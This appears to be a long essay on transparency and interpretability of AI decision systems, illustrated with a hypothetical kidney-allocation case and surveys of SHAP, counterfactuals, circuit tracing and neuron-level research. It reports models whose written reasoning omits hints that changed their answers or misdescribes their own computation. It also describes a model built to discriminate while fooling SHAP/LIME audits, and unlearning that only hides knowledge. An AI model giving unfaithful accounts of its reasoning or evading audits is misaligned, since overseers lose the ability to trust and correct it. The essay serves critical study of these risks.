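Zerilli and colleagues accept that a higher standard would be fair if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people. They saw no similar reason to demand more transparency from machines, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that they can be. Both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably possible. Engineers can inspect and change the design of a program, but neuroscientists cannot yet do this for a judge's beliefs and intentions.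 The program can therefore be made more transparent, and people are also more responsible for how it works, since they built it. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in passing that people have a right to privacy, which machines lack.

Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and acted sensibly on that belief. Investigators needed a design explanation, which was that the system relied heavily on a single sensor.

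Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that the intentional stance works for every neural network. They imagine one that recognises dogs in pictures by combining pixel values, for instance by dividing the seventh power of one by the cube of another, then multiplying by a third and the cube root of a fourth. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to that quantity. A separate program might translate it into something like "has four legs", but nobody could check the translation. They conclude that people must use design explanations for such systems instead.

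This conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds. Explaining the design helped after the crash because engineers could state the fault in a sentence. The kidney system's engineers can describe its design too, but that would not tell the doctors why Anna came first. Demanding design information seems reasonable because vendors can usually provide it, but that information does not replace a missing reason.

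Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that their hidden parts are more worrying. Human minds evolved slowly, in similar surroundings, and work in broadly the same way, so people know roughly what to expect from one another, including the usual prejudices. AI systems differ in their data, goals and design, and they change quickly, so a system might discriminate in a way that no person has and that nobody thinks to look for. Hill sees no double standard because he would be just as wary of a new kind of human with these features.

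People's shared psychology also makes it easier to generalize from research on them. The stockings study tested 52 shoppers, but researchers can learn something about other shoppers from it. Tests of one AI model may reveal little about another company's model, but researchers can run the same model on thousands of invented patients, far more than a surgeon would agree to assess.

Copies of one model also share their mistakes. Suppose that each of three hospitals wrongly turns away 5% of the patients it assesses. If three surgeons make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all of them wrongly turn away the same patient is

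0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or one in 8,000. If the hospitals all use the same model, and it treats the patient's record the same way each time, the chance is one in 20. Real surgeons fall somewhere in between, because they have similar training and often similar prejudices.

Zerilli and colleagues considered the objection that one algorithm can make decisions about millions of people. They replied that a supreme court does so too, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. This is a fair answer to the charge of bias against machines. It also means that a model used in every hospital in a country should meet a much higher standard than one surgeon. In practice, this is most of what their critics want.

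### Whether a language model could live up to its reasons

Peters was writing about explanation programs separate from the model they explain. A single language model can produce both the decision and the stated reason. It generates text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If the model ranks Anna first and writes that tissue match decided it, that sentence can affect how it ranks the next two patients in the same conversation. This is the kind of feedback Peters found missing. The sentence has no effect in a new conversation unless someone has stored it and supplies it again, or has used it to train the model further.

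Suppose a developer trains a language model to follow a set of principles and to state them when asked, and one principle is that a closer tissue match outweighs up to two years of waiting. If the training succeeds, the statement will predict the model's rankings in every conversation. But the surgeon's statement helps to cause her later conduct, because she remembers it and her colleagues hold her to it. Training might have produced the model's statement and its rankings separately, so the model could learn to recite the principle without following it. Strictly, the model meets Peters's condition only if stating a reason changes what it does next. A patient who wants to know how the hospital will treat him may not care about this difference, as long as the statement reliably predicts the rankings.

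An experiment could separate the two possibilities by adapting the clipboard trick. Researchers would show copies of the model the same first pair of patients. Some copies would only choose, while others would choose and give a reason. In a third group, the researchers would alter the record so that the model appeared to have cited waiting time when it had cited tissue match. Every copy would then choose a patient from each of the same 1,000 new pairs, in which one patient has the closer match and the other has waited longer.

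Suppose that copies which cited tissue match favour the closer match in 900 pairs. If copies that gave no reason do so in 890, the stated reason accurately predicted the choices but barely regulated them. If they do so in only 600, giving the reason may have made a large difference, although the copies that cited tissue match might already have favoured closer matches. The altered records would help to settle this, because the researchers chose the reason in them. If copies with those records switched to favouring patients who had waited longer, the recorded reason must be influencing their choices.

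The hospital would also need to test the model in new conversations, on patients unlike those in the training cases, and in situations where the model has no sign that it is being tested. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model. A model could pass them all and still have given an unfaithful account of why it first chose Anna. Passing would also not show that its reasons were good, because a model that openly preferred patients from wealthy districts, and always acted accordingly, would pass too.

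## The view that researchers can make machine reasoning understandable

Engineers can copy a neural network, switch off parts of it and read every number inside, which nobody can do with a human brain. Many researchers conclude that opacity is a technical problem they can solve well enough for people to judge what machines do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". In 2025 he set his company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model from its internals by 2027.

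The methods would give a doctor who has to judge the kidney ranking different kinds of explanation. A few would show her the system's whole rule, some would show which facts affected Anna's ranking, and others would give reasons for choosing Anna without describing the system. The methods also differ in faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output.

### Models simple enough to read

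The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One of her examples predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County in Florida, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts that can draw on more than 130 facts.

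Rudin objects that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always agreed with the model it could replace the model. If a simple explanation agrees with the kidney system on 90% of patients, it misdescribes the system for 100 patients in every 1,000, and none of those 100 can tell that their explanation is wrong. For the other 900, the explanation may give the same ranking as the system but base it on different facts from those the system used.

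She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and number of offences, she finds that simple models often do as well as complex ones. She reasons that if many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that the hospital will find one. Rudin suggests that anyone who sells an opaque model for important decisions should have to report how well readable models do on the same task.

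Readable models can help hospitals find dangerous errors, but they may be less accurate than opaque ones. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, a neural network rated the first as higher-risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler statistical model. But another model, made of readable rules, included one that said asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients had died less often because hospitals treated them aggressively. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see, and the researchers decided that it was too dangerous to use. One of them, Rich Caruana, later worked with other colleagues to build readable models that were about as accurate on pneumonia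 data as the best opaque ones.

Readable models help people make moral judgements more than any other method does. Anyone who reads Rudin's example can see that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age and record, and can object before a court uses it. The approach works less well for scans or free text, where no short list of facts describes the input. A rule with 5,000 lines would also be unreadable in practice, even if each line were plain.

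### Dividing a score among the facts

A hospital that already owns an opaque system might instead want a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. One common kind gives each fact a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. A popular way to calculate these numbers comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how a team should divide its joint earnings. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted his answer to machine learning in a method called SHAP.

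For one fact *i* out of a set of *n* facts, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other facts, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of facts in *S*. The score *v*(S) is what the system would give if it used the facts in *S* and typical values for the rest. The difference *v*(S ∪ {i}) − *v*(S) is how much the score changes when fact *i* is added. The fraction in front gives equal weight to every order in which the facts could be added.

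Suppose that the kidney system gives Anna a score of 0.80, based only on the years of life she would gain and the time she has waited. It would give her 0.20 if it knew neither fact, 0.50 if it knew only the years gained, and 0.30 if it knew only the waiting time. With two facts there are two orders, so each counts for half:

Years gained: ½ (0.50 − 0.20) + ½ (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40

Waiting time: ½ (0.30 − 0.20) + ½ (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20

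The starting score of 0.20 plus these two contributions makes 0.80, so the method accounts for the whole score. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a total always accounts for all of it, gives interchangeable members equal shares, gives nothing to members who never make a difference, and, when two games are combined, gives each member the sum of their shares in the two games.

Years gained therefore counted twice as much as waiting time in Anna's score. Whether they should have is a moral question that the calculation doesn't answer, but Ben can now dispute a specific weighting.

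The average of 0.20 for waiting time also hides a difference he might want to know about. Waiting time adds only 0.10 when the calculation uses typical years gained, but 0.30 when it uses the number of years Anna would gain. The system therefore gives patients with good prospects three times as much credit for the same wait, which many people would think unfair to older patients.

A real system with 300 facts would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets of facts to consider, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so programs estimate the values from a sample. Someone also has to decide what counts as typical. If the comparison patients had all waited ten years, Anna's two years would probably count against her.

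Even exact Shapley values can fail to show how changing an input would affect a program's output. A program might score patients by waiting time alone. If the average score is 0.50 and a patient who has waited six years gets 0.70, the Shapley value for waiting time is 0.20. A seventh year might raise the patient's score to 0.75 or, if scores peak at six years, lower it to 0.60. The Shapley value is 0.20 either way, so the patient cannot tell from it whether waiting longer would help. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau, Been Kim and colleagues proved more generally that, for reasonably flexible models, a family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to a change.

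Developers can also manipulate explanations of this kind. SHAP and a similar method called LIME work by feeding the model artificial records. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a program that judged real people by race but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked artificial. The explanations often pointed to the harmless rule. A regulator who relied on the vendor's explanations could therefore approve a discriminatory system.

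Honest researchers can also fool themselves. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. The hospital could follow a simple version of this advice by running its explanation method on an untrained copy of the kidney system. If the result looked just as sensible, the original explanation should not reassure the doctors.

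### What would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that organisations give such explanations for automated decisions, partly because doing so doesn't require them to reveal the model. To find one, a program searches for the record most similar to the person's own that gets a different result. A bank might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000.

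Anyone who can run the model can check this by entering the higher income. That is an advantage over Shapley values, which depend on what someone chose as typical. But the check covers only one altered record, so the applicant cannot infer from it what would happen if she earned £45,000 and also moved house.

The larger difficulty is that somebody has to choose which counterfactual to give, since many are usually true at once. Under the hospital's published rule, which added a kidney's predicted years to the patient's years of waiting, Ben lost by 15 points to 16. The hospital could truthfully tell him that he would have come first if he had waited 14 months longer. He would also have come first if the opaque model had predicted that a kidney would last 11 years in him rather than 9. Suppose the model would have predicted 11 for a man with the same medical history in a richer district. The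 explanation about waiting time makes the decision look like a fair queue, so Ben might never think to ask whether his postcode affected it.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns of this risk. An organisation can offer a seemingly rational basis for an unjustifiable decision, and so nudge people not to contest it. The article recommends explanations that allow a dialogue, in which the person can question the decision and argue back. Ben, for example, could use a program that answers his own what-if questions, such as whether a different postcode would change the decision. If it would not, he would have some evidence that the system was fair, though it might still be inferring his district from something else, such as the clinic that referred him.

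### Looking inside the network

Shapley values and counterfactuals relate a model's outputs to its inputs without looking at the steps in between. In 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for studying those steps. The researchers trained a substitute for parts of a language model, built from units that each tend to represent one recognisable concept. They ran it on a prompt, recorded which units became active, and drew a graph of how these affected one another and the answer. Then they altered the original model's internal activity to test whether the graph was right. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated a representation of Texas, which led to the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento.

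The method also showed that Claude had explained its own arithmetic incorrectly. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path to estimate the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combined the results. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. Nisbett and Wilson similarly concluded that people often explain their behaviour by citing what would normally cause it.

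Circuit tracing is slow and incomplete. Researchers needed hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a fraction of what the model had computed.

The researchers had used a substitute because a model's own neurons, the small units that make up its layers, seemed too muddled to read. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, called superposition, was that a network without enough neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that he and others misread this evidence. From a preliminary audit of an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive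 and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain obscure. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable.

Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures make sense once researchers watch them develop. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

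His colleagues at the company Goodfire followed with more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). At each step, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they were studying in a language model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom contains what a given neuron responds to, such as a mention of Colorado. A harder test replaced the neuron's activity with a word-by-word simulation based on the description. This reversed 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that any simulation could have reversed.

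Work at Anthropic also supports this view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that researchers can trace circuits through a model's own neurons.

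Several specialists were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers can account for under 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A person can know the meaning of nearly every word in a foreign language and still be unable to follow an argument in it. Similarly, knowing that one neuron represents waiting time and another represents wealthy districts would not tell the doctors how the system combined them to put Anna first.

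But it would tell them where to look. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had trained into models and hidden. They also found that most of the methods they studied for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If a vendor promised that it had trained its system to ignore postcodes, a similar check might reveal whether that was true. The hospital's ordinary tests might miss the old pattern if it returned only for patients unlike those in the tests.

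### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer. If such a model ranked Anna above Ben, the doctors could read why. This would be the easiest of the methods to use, provided the text reflects what determined the answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. When the hint was information that the model had supposedly obtained without permission, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended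 to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

The hospital could run the same test by giving the model 1,000 pairs of patients to rank, then giving it the same pairs with a note saying which patient in each pair the chief surgeon prefers. Suppose the note changed the ranking in 200 pairs and the model mentioned the note in 50 of those. A doctor who read the reasoning for the other 150 would find respectable medical arguments and no sign that the note had changed the ranking.

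Tests without planted hints find lower rates of unfaithful reasoning. In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes to both, and argues for both, is making up at least one of its justifications. By this measure, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was unfaithful in 13% of pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful in 0.04% when it reasoned at length first. The method catches only contradictions, so a model with a consistent hidden bias would look faithful. Other experiments from 2025 found that written reasoning reveals more when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down its steps. A model may well be able to choose between two patients without doing so.

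The newest models seem to need written reasoning less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Such reasoning can mislead a reader whether or not the model has anything like an intention to mislead.

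Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from its old aim of fully understanding how models work, towards methods that can catch problems now. One of these, the Jacobian lens, translates the activity in a model's middle layers into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate ideas a model uses to reach an answer. If the word "wealthy" kept appearing in the lens's output while the model compared Anna and Ben, and the written reasoning mentioned only tissue, the doctors would have good reason to be suspicious. They would still need to change the postcode to find out whether it had affected the ranking.

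### Asking for good reasons instead

Some philosophers think people want the wrong thing from these methods. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes explaining a decision, which helps someone understand what caused it, from justifying it, which shows why it is good. Post hoc methods try to explain decisions and often fail. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that a justification needs only reasons why the decision is good, called justifying reasons, and that these are available even for an opaque system. They conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

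In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) make a related case against transparency. People want transparency so they can contest decisions, plan around them, and make sure that institutions are fair and systems trustworthy. Muralidharan and Savulescu think that understanding why a decision is *correct* serves these goals better. Ben could do nothing with a file of weights. If the hospital told him that Anna's closer match should give her five more years with the kidney, and that its policy is to rank this above four more years of waiting, he could dispute both the medical claim and the policy.

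A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, which studies practical ethics, outlines a hypothetical "justifying AI" that would supply such arguments without trying to describe its own workings. In the pneumonia case, the post suggests, a system that recommended milder treatment for people with asthma would have to give a medical reason, which doctors would probably find absurd. They could then catch the error even though the system was more accurate than its rivals on average.

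This works if bad decisions produce bad arguments, which is less certain. A persuasive program could point out that asthma patients with pneumonia had died less often, and a tired doctor might accept the argument. The hospital could also find good reasons for almost any ranking. One remedy is to demand the best case for Ben as well, under a policy the hospital fixed in advance. If both arguments were equally strong, the doctors would still not know whether a postcode had broken the tie.

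Babic and his co-authors may therefore claim too much when they speak of trusting the *model*. A hundred good justifications for past rankings are limited evidence about the next one, since the system may have produced all hundred rankings by a method that fails on an unusual patient. But the hospital could require a justification for every ranking before it took effect. Doctors would then judge each justification on its merits and would not need to trust the model in general.

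### Minimum levels for machines that make moral decisions

Different machines probably need different levels of interpretability. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) proposes rules for programs that make decisions about matters such as harm and fairness with some independence. It ranks four levels, roughly from easiest to hardest to build. The first is a black box, which gives no explanation. The second is a black box with post hoc explanations. The third is algorithmic transparency, a formal understanding of how the system learns, which might support guarantees about what it will do. The fourth is decomposability, an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision.

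| Kind of system | Minimum that Vijayaraghavan and Badea propose |
|---|---|
| Any black box | Explanations or patterns of decisions that stay consistent across important groups of people |
| Built for one purpose | Guarantees about how it will behave |
| General-purpose | The same guarantees, plus explanations of its reasoning on particular tasks |
| Very large, or made of many programs working together | Strong guarantees about behaviour |
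| Used by several kinds of people | Explanations in both technical and everyday language |

As a general rule, Vijayaraghavan and Badea set a higher minimum level of transparency for more capable systems, because these can affect more people. A program that sorts the news for one reader may need no transparency, but the same program sold to millions could push whole groups of readers towards more extreme opinions. They also advise against systems that learn morality only from examples. They prefer to start from stated principles, since testers can then compare the system's decisions with what the principles require.

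Guarantees are an attractive minimum requirement for the kidney system. Engineers can build some models so that a longer wait never lowers a patient's rank if everything else stays the same. Ben could rely on that without understanding anything else about the system. But he couldn't learn from it how much his wait counted, because a system that gave six years of waiting almost no weight would still satisfy the guarantee.

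The proposal bases the minimum mainly on what a system can do and how widely people use it. The kidney system's mistakes can kill, but because it has one narrow purpose, it would need less explanation than a general-purpose assistant that helps people choose birthday presents. Vijayaraghavan and Badea treat every moral decision as potentially high-stakes, which only partly avoids this result. Their strictest requirement also applies to the general-purpose systems that are hardest to explain. They hoped that language models could meet it by writing out their reasoning, but the faithfulness tests of 2025 made that look doubtful. They describe their rules as based on limited evidence and expect them to change.

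### What still works as models grow

A readable model stays readable however large other models become, but it may fall further behind them in accuracy. If opaque systems keep getting better at predicting how long a kidney will last and point lists do not, the hospital will give up more years of patients' lives by using a rule that everyone can read.

The work needed for Shapley values and counterfactuals depends on the number of facts, not the number of weights. The hospital could use them just as easily on a model a thousand times larger, provided the model still took in the same table of facts. But large models increasingly take whole documents as input. If a model were given Ben's entire medical file, it would be unclear what counted as a single fact, and deleting a sentence might not change the output because another page contained the same information.

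Neurons are harder to keep up with. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each must keep active, for each piece of text, to hold its prediction error within 2.9% of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of these neurons were obscure, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, the number that nobody understood would rise from

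0.03 × 14,000 = 420

to

0.03 × 286,000 = 8,580.

The growth varied a lot between families, and was only 1.4-fold in one. AI agents can already write the descriptions, so labour may not be the obstacle for long. The doctors would still need someone to condense hundreds of thousands of descriptions into a page, and by Sarkar's argument, that page would lose more as models grow.

A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may fail in situations nobody foresaw. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers took up interpretability research largely to anticipate how models would behave in those situations.

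Written reasoning may become less useful as models get larger. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answers changed. On most of the tasks they studied, larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning. Justifications and guarantees about behaviour depend on whether people can grasp the good reasons, not on the model's size. A committee can read a one-page case for Anna whether the model behind it has a million weights or a trillion.

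The physicist Mario Krenn, of the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He calls this a "dystopia of future science", but thinks that tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the proof about SHAP, worked with colleagues to extract concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. They tried to teach these concepts to grandmasters through puzzles instead of verbal explanations. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas, though it is hard to tell how fully.

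Chess players can test such a lesson by seeing whether it helps them win games. Doctors who learned to recognise the kidney system's pattern in forty blood values could likewise check it against which transplanted kidneys were later rejected. But if they practised until they weighed waiting time as the system does, they would have learned to agree with it, and no later result would show whether they were right to.

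## Whether complexity biases people's judgement

Explanations, test results and written reasoning help the doctors only if the doctors judge them on their merits. But a system's complexity might by itself sway them, making a ranking seem cleverer or more suspect than it is. Some writers call this complexity bias, though they use the term in incompatible ways.

### Meanings of "complexity bias"

The term "complexity bias" is common in popular psychology. Farnam Street's *Complexity Bias*, an article on a decision-making website, describes a fallacy that "leads us to give undue credence to complex concepts". Ness Labs' *Complexity Bias* defines it as a tendency to prefer complex explanations to simple ones. For example, a person who is always tired might ask a doctor to test their iron levels while ignoring an obvious lack of sleep.

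The evidence in these articles is thin. Farnam Street cites a 1989 experiment in which people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them by asking about other sets of three. Most proposed complicated rules, but the actual rule was any three ascending numbers. However, "numbers that rise by two" is a natural guess from 2, 4, 6, and someone who asks only about sets that fit this guess will never learn that it is too narrow. Their mistake may have come from poor testing rather than a taste for complexity.

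The term "complexity bias" has no settled meaning in AI ethics. *BiasScope* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers and favour complex ones even when a simpler answer is just as good. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* (2026) describes nearly the opposite, a bias among users against complex algorithms.

People may prefer complicated explanations, trust a machine more because they cannot follow it, or reject it for that reason. These possibilities are best considered separately, because a doctor could like long explanations and still distrust a machine that gives none. A preference for complexity is a bias only if people give complexity more credit than it deserves.

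### Simple and complicated explanations

In 2007 the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose aliens whose symptoms might come from one disease or two. According to a review in *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024), people generally favoured the simpler explanation. When they knew how common the diseases were, they chose the more probable explanation, even if it was more complicated.

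The simpler explanation is not always the likelier one. Suppose that one disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and causes both of a patient's symptoms. Two other diseases each affect 1 person in 20, independently of each other, and each causes one symptom. The chance of having both is

1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400,

so the explanation with two diseases is two and a half times as likely.

Other research found that people prefer complex explanations. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues collected explanations from websites such as Wikipedia and a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain terms. Longer explanations, and those with more causes, got higher ratings. People may want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. But someone who knows a subject well can usually write more about it, so some of the longer explanations may have been better.

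Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, proposed that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. They noted that explaining a team's Super Bowl loss by saying "because they scored fewer points" is accurate but unsatisfying. In their experiments, they described some events with one relevant detail and others with three. More complex explanations satisfied people more in both cases, but satisfaction rose faster with the explanation's complexity when the event was complex.

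Samuel Johnson and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these findings. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation *H* given the evidence *E* is proportional to

P(H) × P(E | H),

where P(H) is how likely the explanation was beforehand and P(E | H) is how strongly it would lead one to expect the evidence. Johnson's group argued that people treat simplicity as a sign that P(H) is high and complexity as a sign that P(E | H) is high. This is sensible as a rule of thumb, since two diseases are usually rarer than one but have more ways to produce the symptoms. People also favoured simple explanations less for social systems than for physical ones. If that holds for hospitals, doctors may accept a more complicated account of who gets a kidney than of why a kidney failed.

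Blom and colleagues tested explanations from a reasoning program that detects events such as illegal fishing. Their software produced several versions of each explanation by removing different kinds of information, and 111 online participants rated the versions in pairs. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the more detailed version scored significantly higher, by a fairly lenient threshold, on all five questions, such as whether the explanation was satisfying and trustworthy.

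Participants valued statements that connected the facts to the conclusion, such as why certain conditions produce fog, but they found no advantage in a version that spelled out each logical step. When an explanation of a heatwave added that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25, one participant called this "common sense". Five people with a defence background reacted in much the same way. The ratings measured satisfaction, so they do not show whether the detailed versions would have led to better decisions.

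None of this shows that people prefer complexity in general, and an explanation that fills a real gap deserves its higher rating. Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues found something closer to a bias, which Blom and colleagues also describe. People preferred more detailed explanations even when they considered the details causally irrelevant. Doctors might find a case for Anna more convincing if it mentioned her job and home town, although neither was relevant to the ranking.

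### Choosing between prediction methods

An overly complex prediction method can also make the hospital's predictions worse. Suppose the hospital has records of ten old transplants and wants to predict from a patient's age how long a kidney will last. A straight line misses the ten results by a year on average. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can match all ten exactly, but it does so by fitting the chance variation in those cases as well as any real pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. For new patients, the line might be wrong by 1.2 years and the curve by four.

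*Humans neglect complexity in predictive model selection* describes experiments in which people chose between predictive models and could see the data behind them. Participants gave too little weight to the models' complexity and often preferred overfitted ones. They partly made up for this by changing the threshold at which they chose a model, but they still undervalued simple models, especially when data were scarce or noisy.

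These participants seem to have wanted a close fit and overlooked the complexity that produced it. A vendor could exploit this by showing the hospital how closely its system matches last year's transplants. Results for patients outside the training data would be much better evidence.

People seem to behave differently when they have to find the pattern themselves. Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, showed people data and asked them to predict what would come next. When several models fitted the data, people tended to settle on the same simple ones. Many who predicted successfully could not describe the model they were using. People might avoid complexity when they have to find the pattern themselves and ignore it when somebody else has found it, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

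Complexity can also make people forget that a method may be wrong. In *Model Uncertainty*, Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) asked people to estimate a company's value without knowing which of two models was correct. If one model gives 100 and the other 60, and both are equally likely to be right, a sensible estimate is 80. When the models were highly complex, participants entirely neglected the uncertainty about which one was correct. Doctors who work hard to understand one complicated way of ranking patients might similarly stop asking whether the hospital should use a different one.

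### When a simple method disappoints

*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of complexity by giving everyone identical advice. In the first experiment, 509 people forecast demand for ten products, using a chart of each product's demand in ten earlier periods. They then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own.

One group learned only that an algorithm had made the forecasts. Another learned that the algorithm took the average of the ten periods, and a third learned that it was a neural network and saw the calculations. The researchers had arranged for both methods to give the same numbers. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

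weight on advice = (first forecast − final forecast) ÷ (first forecast − advice).

Someone who forecast 800, saw advice of 1,000 and settled on 900 would score

(800 − 900) ÷ (800 − 1,000) = 0.5, or 50%.

The working paper by Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, gives these averages:

| What people knew about the method | Weight on advice | Error of final forecast (units) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) |
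|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 111 | 3.65 |
| It was an average | 36.5% | 135 | 6.36 |
| It was a neural network | 55.6% | 107 | 4.64 |

People who learned that the method was a plain average used it less, and their forecasts were 21% less accurate than those of people who knew nothing about the method. Yet an average was the best possible method for these products, because their demand varied around a constant level. Copying the advice would have given an error of only 66.

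People who saw the neural network's calculations said they understood the algorithm better than those who knew nothing about it, and they also relied on it more, so their greater reliance does not show that people trust what they cannot follow. Most of the difference came from people who thought the average was too simple for the job. Those who thought a method was more complex than necessary did not rely on it significantly more or less than those who thought its complexity was about right.

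In a second experiment, Lehmann and colleagues told participants beforehand that demand fluctuated around a constant level, which made it easier to see why an average would work. Reliance on the advice no longer differed significantly between the groups. This suggests that people had undervalued the average because they expected the problem to be harder than it was. People could resist Rudin's readable models for the same reason. If the hospital replaced its neural network with a short list of points, it would be wise to show the doctors first that the list predicts just as well.

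### Difficult tasks and the authority of machines

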